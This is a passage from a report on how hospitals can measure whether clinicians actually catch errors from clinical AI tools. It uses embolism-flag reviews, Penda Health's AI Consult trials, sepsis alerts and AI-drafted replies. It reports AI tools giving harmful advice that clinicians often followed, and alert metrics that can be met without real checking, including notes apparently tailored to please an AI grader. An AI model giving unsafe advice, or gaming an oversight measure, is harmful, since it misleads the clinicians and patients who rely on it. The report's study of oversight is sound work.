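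Some kinds of later action are much better evidence than others. By the end of the next day, doctors had done something in the patient's record after 70% of the messages they opened themselves and 58% of the messages someone else opened. These patients had just left the hospital, so their doctors had many reasons to look at their records. The gap was proportionally larger for medication actions (22% versus 10%) and remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for other differences. But even medication actions include simply viewing the medication list.

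The blood-pressure trial shows how often a matching order would have happened anyway. Without the alert, 34.6% of patients received one, compared with 49.9% with it. So about seven in ten of the matching orders in the alert group would probably have occurred regardless:

34.6 ÷ 49.9 ≈ 69%

In a log from the alert group alone, all of them would appear to be due to the alert. The inbox messages also came from a randomized trial, in which the alerts neither increased outpatient visits nor reduced hospital readmissions.

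Viswanadham, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates*, used a stricter definition of response for 2.85 million alerts in New York primary care. They counted an alert as acted on only if it led to a substantive action, such as opening an order set, placing an order or documenting a diagnosis. Acknowledging, deferring or dismissing an alert did not count. By this definition, clinicians acted on 14.65% of alerts.

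Counting orders placed from the alert as responses avoids treating a forced click as engagement. However, it leaves out doctors who close the alert and order the same test from the usual menu, and it includes doctors who place an order from the alert but never sign it. In the blood-pressure trial, doctors placed the recommended blood test from 28.2% of alerts and signed 32.5% of those orders, so only about 9% of alerts led directly to a signed test.

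The 14.65% figure is also of little help in interpreting the other alerts. More than 60% of all alerts had no record of how they were resolved, so Viswanadham and colleagues could not fully separate alerts that clinicians overrode from those that the software removed automatically.

### When experts review the disagreements

In radiology, when a signed report contradicts the AI's result, researchers need another expert to decide which was right. Northwell Health, a hospital network in New York, set up such a review for Aidoc's embolism tool. AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* reports the results, which the radiologist Shlomit Goldberg-Stein presented at the Radiological Society of North America's 2024 annual meeting.

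The study included 32,501 scans from September 2021 to February 2023. Radiologists entered "yes" or "no" for embolism in a required field of the report. The team checked these entries with language-processing software and resolved discrepancies by hand. Misread reports were therefore less likely to create false disagreements than in Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' study. The radiologist and the AI disagreed on 708 scans, or 2.18%. The experts agreed with the radiologist on 545 of these and with the AI on 163, or 23%.

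The published percentages also allow a rough split by type of disagreement. Radiologists disagreed with 8.49% of the AI's positive results and 1.56% of its negative ones. Together these must add up to 708:

0.0849 × flagged scans + 0.0156 × (32,501 − flagged scans) = 708

The AI must therefore have flagged about 2,900 scans. The counts below may be off by a few because the percentages are rounded.

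| Disagreement | Scans | Radiologist right | AI right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flagged a clot, radiologist reported none | 246 | 153 | 93 |
| AI found no clot, radiologist reported one | 462 | 392 | 70 |
| Total | 708 | 545 | 163 |

Radiologists rejected 246 of about 2,900 flags, or 8.5%. The experts found that 153 of the rejected flags were false and that the radiologists had missed clots in the other 93. A hospital that used the rejection rate as the error rate of either the AI or the radiologists would therefore count some of the other's errors. The shares of the two kinds of error can also differ between hospitals. In the review that DOTmed described, experts sided with the radiologist on 85.6% of rejected flags, compared with about 62% here.

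The rejection rate also leaves out the second row of the table, which contains most of the disagreements, including about 392 clots that radiologists found and the AI missed. The AI was right in 23% of disagreements overall, but this rate was more than a third when it had flagged a clot and only 15% when it had not.

Radiologists and AI can also agree on a wrong diagnosis. Goldberg-Stein's team counted 3,137 scans with an embolism. That almost exactly equals the number of scans on which both the radiologist and the AI reported a clot, plus the disputed clots that the experts confirmed, so the team seems to have accepted every agreed diagnosis as correct. But the radiologists had seen the AI's output and may have copied some of its mistakes. Both reported no clot on about 29,100 scans. If 1% of those scans did contain a clot, both missed about 290, roughly three times the 93 that the review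 caught.

Experts could estimate how often these shared errors occur by reading a random sample of the scans on which the clinician and the AI agreed, without seeing the AI's result or the original report. They would need a large sample, since the errors are probably rare.

### What radiologists say about false alarms

Radiologists should often reject alerts from a poor tool. Del Gaizo (2026), in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely with an AI that detects bleeding in the brain. Only 12 (18.5%) agreed that false alarms were infrequent enough to be acceptable, and 22 (33.8%) agreed that the time spent on false alarms outweighed the benefits. In free-text comments, respondents often attributed the false alarms to calcium deposits and image artifacts, and one asked for the AI to be removed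 completely.

False alarms can outnumber true ones even when the AI is fairly accurate, because most head scans show no bleeding. Suppose 30 of 1,000 scans show a hemorrhage. An AI that detects 90% of hemorrhages and wrongly flags 5% of the other scans would raise 27 true alarms and about 49 false ones. A radiologist who never made a mistake would reject nearly two thirds of all the alarms.

Half of the respondents said they trusted the AI when it agreed with their own reading, but only two (3.1%) said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. This distrust is understandable after many false alarms, but it could lead radiologists to reject the occasional true alarm too quickly. At Northwell, the experts found that more than a third of rejected flags were correct, although that was for a different tool and condition. The survey did not measure whether radiologists who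 distrust a flag look again before rejecting it.

The survey also suggests that false alarms affect radiologists beyond the time needed to close them. Twenty respondents (30.8%) said that frequent false alarms made them second-guess their decisions, and a few comments mentioned extra consultations. Seven comments described AI results that were late or unavailable. If a hospital counted a late flag as rejected, it would record a rejection that the radiologist never made.

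These are opinions from radiologists in a single teleradiology practice, and Del Gaizo did not compare them with the AI's actual error rate. The percentages also group neutral answers with disagreement, so some respondents outside the 18.5% may have been neutral about the false alarms. Only four respondents said they looked less carefully after a negative AI result, but people may not notice or admit this. The reading experiments with mammograms are better evidence of whether it happens.

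### Letting radiologists record a rejection

Asking radiologists to mark wrong AI results would remove some of the guesswork. Carey, in *ECR*, reports on a discussion of this idea at the European Congress of Radiology in March 2026. Sergey Morozov, an AI consultant, described a pilot project by Peter Mildenberger that aims to let radiologists reject an AI result within the image archive. Hugh Harvey, a radiologist and consultant, said busy radiologists are unlikely to search a manual for an email address to report a single case. He wants vendors to let them report problems within their normal workflow.

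Morozov added that "there should be somebody who will check what's actually rejected." The Northwell figures support this, since a vendor that treated every rejected flag as a false alarm would have mislabeled about 93 real clots. A button that applied only to the AI's flags would have captured just 246 of the 708 disagreements, so radiologists also need a way to record what the AI missed.

Harvey argued that trends matter more than single cases. If every radiologist in a department consistently disagrees with the AI, the AI probably has a problem, but if only one does, the problem may be that radiologist. This is a sensible way to decide where to look first, though the outlier could also be the only person checking. Small numbers also make outliers common. A radiologist who receives one embolism flag a month, about the average in Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' study, might reject three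 of 12 in a year by chance. Some attendees also worried that others could use a recorded disagreement against them, which could discourage people from pressing the button.

IHE's *AI Result Assessment for Imaging (AIRA)* (2025), a profile now in trial use, offers a common format for these verdicts. An assessor can mark each AI result as accepted, modified or rejected, or add a finding that the AI missed. Two further labels, "unable to assess" and "unassessed," distinguish uncertain or missing judgments from rejections.

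The profile does not define when to use each label, so two hospitals could use "rejected" differently. It also has no severity levels, so a falsely reported clot that could have led to unnecessary treatment and a harmless mark on an artifact would both be "rejected." If the AI saves its findings as a screenshot, the radiologist can only accept or reject the whole image, so either verdict would be partly wrong for an image with three correct nodules and one false one.

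Hospitals could avoid asking radiologists for a verdict by comparing the AI's findings with the signed report. Kämmerer and colleagues, who call this implicit validation, point out that if the AI finds no collapsed lung and the report doesn't mention one, the radiologist may have checked and found nothing, or may have missed one. A radiologist may also leave a correct AI finding out of the report because it has no bearing on the patient's care, so a finding's absence from the report doesn't make it a false alarm. AIRA allows for this with a separate label for clinically relevant results.

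The greatest risk in using AIRA to monitor an AI's performance may be that it automatically counts unmarked findings as accepted. Assessors must document every incorrect finding, which is workable if a dedicated reviewer goes through every result. But suppose that in a busy reading room the AI produces 100 findings, ten of them wrong, and radiologists mark only four of the ten. The record would show 96 accepted findings and an error rate of 4% instead of 10%. If the hospital recorded unmarked findings as "unassessed" instead, it would at least know how many results had no recorded verdict.

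## Using the records to judge human oversight

Human oversight of a clinical AI means a person can, in practice, notice and correct its errors before they harm a patient. Hover and dwell records are relevant to only a small part of this. A more direct measure is how often clinicians reject the AI's output when it is wrong. In each of two studies of ordinary care in Kenyan clinics, clinicians rejected only about four in ten harmful recommendations.

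### Four conditions for oversight

To oversee an AI, a clinician has to see its output in time, be able to judge it, be free to reject it, and reject it when it is wrong.

| Condition | What a hover or dwell record contributes | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the output in time | Some evidence, if the hover came before the decision | Display times, eye tracking |
| Can judge it | Almost nothing | Test cases with known answers |
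| Is free to reject it | Nothing | Interviews, workloads, incentives |
| Rejects it when it is wrong | Nothing by itself | The final decision, compared with the patient's true condition |

An alert can arrive before the decision and still be too late. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult that checks clinicians' notes during a visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda first considered running the check when the clinician sent the patient to the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and it was awkward to take it back, but a log would have recorded the alert as on time.

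Looking closely at an output doesn't guarantee good judgment either. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* cites a randomized study in which systematically biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 9 to 11 percentage points. Showing clinicians the AI's explanations did not prevent the loss.

How free clinicians are to reject a flag depends partly on how much effort it takes. A radiologist who can accept a flag with one click but has to write a paragraph to reject it will probably accept some doubtful flags when busy. The hover log would look the same if rejecting also took one click.

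### What the rules require

The EU AI Act treats an AI medical device as high-risk if it needs approval from an outside body. Article 14 requires the maker to design such a system so that people can oversee it. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

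The Act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. Makers and hospitals must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act doesn't explicitly require a medical AI's log to record whether anyone looked at an output, so a system could comply without recording hovers.

These duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to August 2, 2028.

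In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic AI as a medical device, but much of the advice to hospitals on monitoring it is voluntary. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and hospital group, published guidance recommending that hospitals keep monitoring AI tools after installing them and report safety problems. The FDA lets makers describe planned updates in a "predetermined change control plan." A hospital that tracks hover rates needs to know when those updates arrive.

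The European Society of Radiology gives similar advice. According to *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, it holds that software providers are legally responsible for monitoring a product after it goes on sale, and it expects radiologists to help by checking outputs, reporting incidents and giving structured feedback.

None of these rules sets a minimum share of AI errors that a clinician must catch. A hospital that wants to know whether its oversight works has to measure that itself.

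### Two departments and 50 wrong flags

Suppose experts identify 50 false embolism flags in each of two hospital departments. Radiologists in department A hovered over 40 of them (80%) and rejected 20. Those in department B hovered over only 15 (30%) but rejected 40. The correction rate is the share of wrong outputs that clinicians rejected:

department A: 20 ÷ 50 = 40%

department B: 40 ÷ 50 = 80%

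The 95% intervals run from 28% to 54% for A and from 67% to 89% for B, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Ranking the departments by hover rate would put them in the wrong order. Radiologists in department B rejected at least 25 alerts without hovering, perhaps because they had already searched the scan and found no clot.

A high correction rate can also come from rejecting too many flags. A department that rejected every flag would score 100% but dismiss every real clot the AI found. The next table adds 300 correct flags in each department, and 20 clots the AI missed.

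| | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
| False flags hovered over | 40 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| False flags rejected | 20 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Correct flags rejected | 6 of 300 | 30 of 300 |
| Clots missed by the AI but found by radiologists | 8 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Patients wrongly diagnosed after a false flag | 30 | 10 |
| Patients with an undiagnosed clot | 18 | 36 |

Department B spares 20 patients a wrong diagnosis but leaves 18 more with an undiagnosed clot. Which department does less harm depends on the patients, because blood thinners can cause serious bleeding and an untreated clot can kill. If department B rejected only 2% of correct flags, as A does, it would leave 12 clots undiagnosed and do better than A on both measures.

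The correction rate should be calculated separately for the 20 clots that the AI missed, and it is 40% for department A and 70% for B. These errors may be harder to catch than false flags. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, similarly says that reviewers may find omissions particularly difficult to catch because they have to recognize that something is absent.

A correction rate also depends on how hard the cases are. Finding 8 of 20 missed clots might be poor work or the best anyone could do on those scans, so a comparison with unaided reading is useful, as in the British mammography experiment.

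Hospitals can't calculate these rates by reviewing only the cases where the radiologist and the AI disagreed. On a yes-or-no question, a radiologist who disagrees with a wrong AI answer is right, so the only AI errors in such a review are ones the radiologist corrected. Northwell's experts, for example, found 153 rejected false flags. The correction rate would be 75% if radiologists there had also accepted 50 false flags, but 34% if they had accepted 300.

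### Finding cases where the AI was wrong

Researchers can find wrong outputs in ordinary care or arrange for clinicians to meet them in a test.

| Source of wrong cases | Realism | Sample size | Patient safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later expert review of ordinary cases | High, because clinicians worked as usual | Small unless experts review a great many cases | No added risk, but often too late to help the patient |
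| Follow-up imaging | High, but only for patients who come back | Small and unrepresentative | No added risk if doctors would have ordered the scan anyway |
| Reader study | Lower, because readers know it is a test | As large as readers' time allows | No risk |
| Test cases placed in the normal queue | Fairly high, if clinicians can't recognize them | Moderate, since each case takes up working time | Could delay real patients or enter a real record |

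Later review is probably the best choice for a large hospital, provided experts also sample cases where everyone agreed. The main obstacle is that errors are rare. If the AI flags 10.7% of scans and 15% of the flags are false, it takes about 3,100 scans to find 50 false flags. A large department could collect that many scans, but a radiologist with the average workload in the embolism study would need 25 years.

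In reader studies, researchers can choose difficult cases instead of waiting for them to occur. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 kinds of finding on 40 X-rays of dogs. The researchers chose many images on which earlier experts had disagreed. Some participants saw the AI's output immediately, and the others had to record a provisional answer first.

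Participants who answered before seeing the AI's output agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their provisional answers. The common advice that radiologists should read the scan before looking at the AI may therefore help them reject wrong outputs, but it may also make them reject correct ones. In this study the AI was more accurate than the participants, so ignoring it tended to make their answers less accurate. A correction rate alone would have made the answer-first rule look better than it was.

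Test cases in the normal queue would show behavior closer to everyday practice. A hospital could insert an old scan with a known diagnosis and a wrong AI output, then reveal the test as soon as the radiologist signed the report. It would have to keep that report out of patients' records and prevent the test case from delaying an urgent scan. It should never put a deliberately wrong output on a current patient's scan.

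### What happened to AI Consult's warnings

AI Consult uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, a large language model. The 2025 version reviews the notes each time the clinician moves on from a section such as the diagnosis or medications. A green check mark means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can ignore. A red pop-up marks a serious concern that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing.

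Korom and colleagues compared 57 clinicians who had the tool with 49 who did not, at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. The two groups handled 20,589 and 18,990 visits, respectively. The abstract gives a total of 39,849, which is 270 more than the sum of those figures. Several of the researchers work for Penda or for OpenAI, which funded the study.

The software ran in shadow mode for clinicians without the tool, logging each color but displaying nothing. This showed how often clinicians fixed a problem without being warned, a comparison that most alert logs lack.

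Penda's main measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the AI's last rating of at least one section was red. The rate started at 35% to 40% both for clinicians with the tool and for those without it, so the warnings were making little difference. After Penda sped up the software and coached clinicians, the rate fell to 20% among those with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

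Independent physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated 5,666 of the visits. During the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Two physicians rating the same visit agreed only modestly more often than chance would predict on whether it contained an error, with scores of 0.22 to 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

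The ratings also make it possible to check what the final color meant.

| Part of the visit | Error rate when left in red | Left in yellow | Left in green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Tests ordered | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

For treatments, a red verdict was a useful warning. But the physicians found no clinically meaningful error in about a third of the treatments left in red, so some clinicians who ignored the alert were probably right. The physicians also found an error in a third of the treatments left in green, which the AI had not flagged. For tests, the color was unrelated to the error rate, so a clinician who worked hard to clear those alerts may have gained nothing.

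The left-in-red rate therefore measures how clinicians respond to the AI, but it doesn't separate good warnings from bad ones. Two other studies at Penda separated the two, which allows the stronger test of oversight.

### How often the clinicians rejected harmful advice

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) evaluated an earlier version of the system, which clinicians used by clicking a button. A panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 and judged the AI's advice potentially harmful in 115. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reports the same research group's later randomized trial of the newer version. In that trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

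| What clinicians did with harmful advice | Earlier version, 2024 | Red alerts in the trial, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Followed it fully | 25 | 9 |
| Followed it partly | 42 | 16 |
| Did not follow it | 48 | 17 |
| Correction rate | 42% | 40% |

The trial's counts come from a chart that links each alert's quality to the clinician's response. With only 42 unsafe alerts, the true rate could be anywhere from 27% to 56%. The two studies also defined harmful advice differently, so the close match between their results may be partly luck.

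In every visit in the 2024 sample, a clinician had deliberately asked for the AI's advice, so the engagement rate was 100% by any definition. More than half of the harmful recommendations still appeared, at least in part, in the final notes. The researchers found no patients harmed as a result.

Clinicians in that study seemed more willing to follow bad advice than good, but part of the difference may be reluctance to change a plan. They adopted 58% of the harmful recommendations, while the AI reduced or removed the risk in only 22% of the visits where the clinician's first notes had raised a safety concern. These figures are not entirely comparable, because a clinician can follow some harmful advice by doing nothing, whereas following helpful advice means changing the plan. An audit of the most serious cases found that most were omissions, such as the AI endorsing a wrong treatment that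 the clinician had already written down.

The audit also found that many of the serious cases were judgment calls, and that one reviewer had contributed 10 of the 37. If some of the "harmful" advice was acceptable, the clinicians who followed it made no mistake, so the 42% is hard to interpret as a correction rate.

The trial gives a better comparison between good and bad advice, because every case began with a red alert. Experts rated 918 of the 1,000 alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians did not follow 206 of these:

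206 ÷ 918 ≈ 22%

Clinicians rejected unsafe alerts almost twice as often as good ones (40% versus 22%). This suggests that they were using some judgment, but they still at least partly followed most of the unsafe alerts. Because the tool was designed to make clinicians acknowledge every red alert, a log of acknowledgments would have been little help in finding this pattern.

Experts rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans more highly when clinicians had the tool, but patients did not clearly do better. Among the 9,691 patients in the trial, treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of those whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

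The time clinicians spent was not a consistent guide to quality either. In the study by Korom and colleagues, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. In the trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups, even though the notes improved.

### An older example from sepsis

Researchers had linked clinicians' logged responses to alerts with patient deaths before language models were in common use. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) alerted hospital staff to patients who might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Clinicians could open the alert and record whether they thought the patient had sepsis. *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (Henry et al., 2022) reported that clinicians at five hospitals evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those.

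*Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams et al., 2022) followed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before anyone started antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours.

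Prompt confirmation may have led to earlier treatment, but it may also reflect a well-staffed ward or a patient with obvious symptoms, and statistical adjustment can remove only part of such differences. All 6,877 patients had sepsis, so every alert in the analysis was correct. The study is therefore evidence about responding quickly to correct alerts and can't show whether clinicians rejected false ones.

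### Editing a draft without fixing the error

AI drafts pose a slightly different test, because the clinician has to read the output to use it. Biro and colleagues (2025) simulated this with 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, each physician received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The researchers checked whether the physicians removed the errors before sending the replies.

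According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors in the AI's drafts. If that range applies to each of the four drafts, the correction rate was between 25% and 35%. Yet 75% of the participants considered the drafts safe.

Seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without any edits. At least four others must have edited each draft but left the error in place. A hospital that counted edits as a sign of checking would have credited these physicians with oversight.

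People can do much better when the errors are easier to see. *For the record* cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A garbled drug name stands out, but physicians would have to know the patient's situation to notice that a fluent reply leaves out an urgent warning.

### When the measure becomes a target

Hover rates and dwell times can rise without any wrong diagnoses being corrected. If a hospital tells its radiologists to hover over at least 60% of AI alerts, they can meet the target by sweeping the cursor across each alert before signing, and the vendor can help by making the alert bigger. A target for dwell time is just as easy to meet. Radiologists could leave the preview open while they answer email, or the hospital could require a typed reply, which lengthens dwell time whether or not anyone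 thinks harder.

Penda's left-in-red rate is harder to lower by idle clicking, because an alert normally stays red until the clinician changes something. But the AI that raises the alert also determines whether the clinician has dealt with it. The rate falls equally whether the clinician clears the alert by correcting the treatment, adding a sentence to the notes or following bad advice.

Korom and colleagues found a possible sign of this problem. The tool seemed to reduce treatment errors by 13% when physicians graded the visits, but by 19% to 22% when OpenAI's models graded them. The researchers suggest this may be an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. Clinicians may have learned to write notes that a language model would rate highly.

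Penda also sent clinicians their own left-in-red rates and told them which tenth of their peer group they fell into. Many were surprised by their position. Over the study, the rate at the 10th percentile, among the clinicians who left the fewest alerts in red, fell from 20% to zero. About 4% of the red alerts in the later trial were unsafe, so a clinician who clears every alert will probably follow some unsafe ones. At the 90th percentile, the rate rose again toward the end, and the researchers suspect that these clinicians had disengaged.

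Penda introduced the rankings together with coaching and support from colleagues, so their separate effect is unknown. The rankings may well have helped in a setting where most warnings were good. Ranking radiologists would be riskier, because each one sees too few wrong flags to give a reliable correction rate. A radiologist who fears a low ranking may accept a doubtful flag or recommend another scan to be safe. Attendees at the 2026 European radiology congress had already worried that others might use recorded disagreements against them.

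### Logs as evidence in court

A court can order a hospital to hand over its logs in a malpractice case, and an engagement record could damage the radiologist's defense whatever it contains. If the radiologist missed a clot that the AI had flagged, the patient's lawyer can use a hover to argue that the radiologist saw the warning and ignored it, or the lack of one to argue that the radiologist never looked. The second argument is weak, since people often look at an alert without moving the mouse, but a jury may not know that.

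Disagreeing with an AI already seems to increase the risk of blame. Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked US adults to act as jurors in an invented lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain-bleed case, about 73% sided with the patient when the AI had detected the bleed, compared with 50% when the AI had missed it too. For lung cancer, the figures were about 79% and 64%. Participants tended to be more lenient when told that the AI raised many false alarms.

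Participants answered individually, based on a short online description. Real jurors hear experts from both sides and deliberate together, which might weaken or strengthen the effect. Still, a radiologist who knows about such results has a reason to accept flags they believe are false. This makes them less free to reject flags, and oversight depends on that freedom.

A lawsuit also concerns the one case that went wrong, so jurors would not normally see the 40 false flags that the same department had correctly rejected. A hospital that regularly measured how often the AI was wrong and how often its staff corrected those errors could at least put the disputed decision in context.

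### Why hospitals should still keep the records

Without records, a hospital may be unable to tell a software failure from a staff failure. Early in Penda's rollout, an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen died after a visit in which AI Consult had produced several red alerts with recommendations to give oxygen and reassess the child's breathing. Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician had seen the alerts, because the software did not yet track acknowledgments and did not reliably display red alerts. The display needed fixing if the clinician never saw them, but training or staffing might have been the problem if the clinician saw and dismissed them.

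Records can also prompt people to investigate. Penda saw from the small gap between the two groups' left-in-red rates in the first month that the alerts were having little effect. Staff then watched clinicians at work and found that the AI's responses were often too slow to be useful, and engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds. Treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool in the first month, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and 13% lower afterward. The coaching probably contributed too, but without the log Penda would have had less reason to start it.

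Hover records could serve the same purpose in radiology. If a department's hover rate drops from 30% to 5% on the day of a software update, the alert has probably moved or stopped appearing, and someone should check the screens. This check requires no assumption about what any radiologist was thinking. Hospitals can run it with department-level figures and promise staff that managers won't use the data for pay or discipline.

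### What a report of engagement data should state

Anyone who publishes hover rates, dwell times or similar figures should state:

- what the alert looked like, which software versions were in use and when they changed;
- what counted as a hover or a dismissal, including any minimum duration and the precision of the time stamps;
- how many alerts the system sent, how many appeared on screen, and how many appeared before the decision to the person who made it;
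- how many clinicians took part, how many alerts each received, and the margin of error for any individual rate;
- whether anyone had checked the log against eye tracking or direct observation in the same interface;
- how many AI outputs were wrong, who decided that, and whether they also reviewed cases where the clinician and the AI agreed;
- how often clinicians rejected wrong outputs, how often they rejected correct ones, and how often they caught what the AI had missed;
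- who supplied the data and paid for the study, and whether the clinicians had a target to meet or knew that someone was measuring them.
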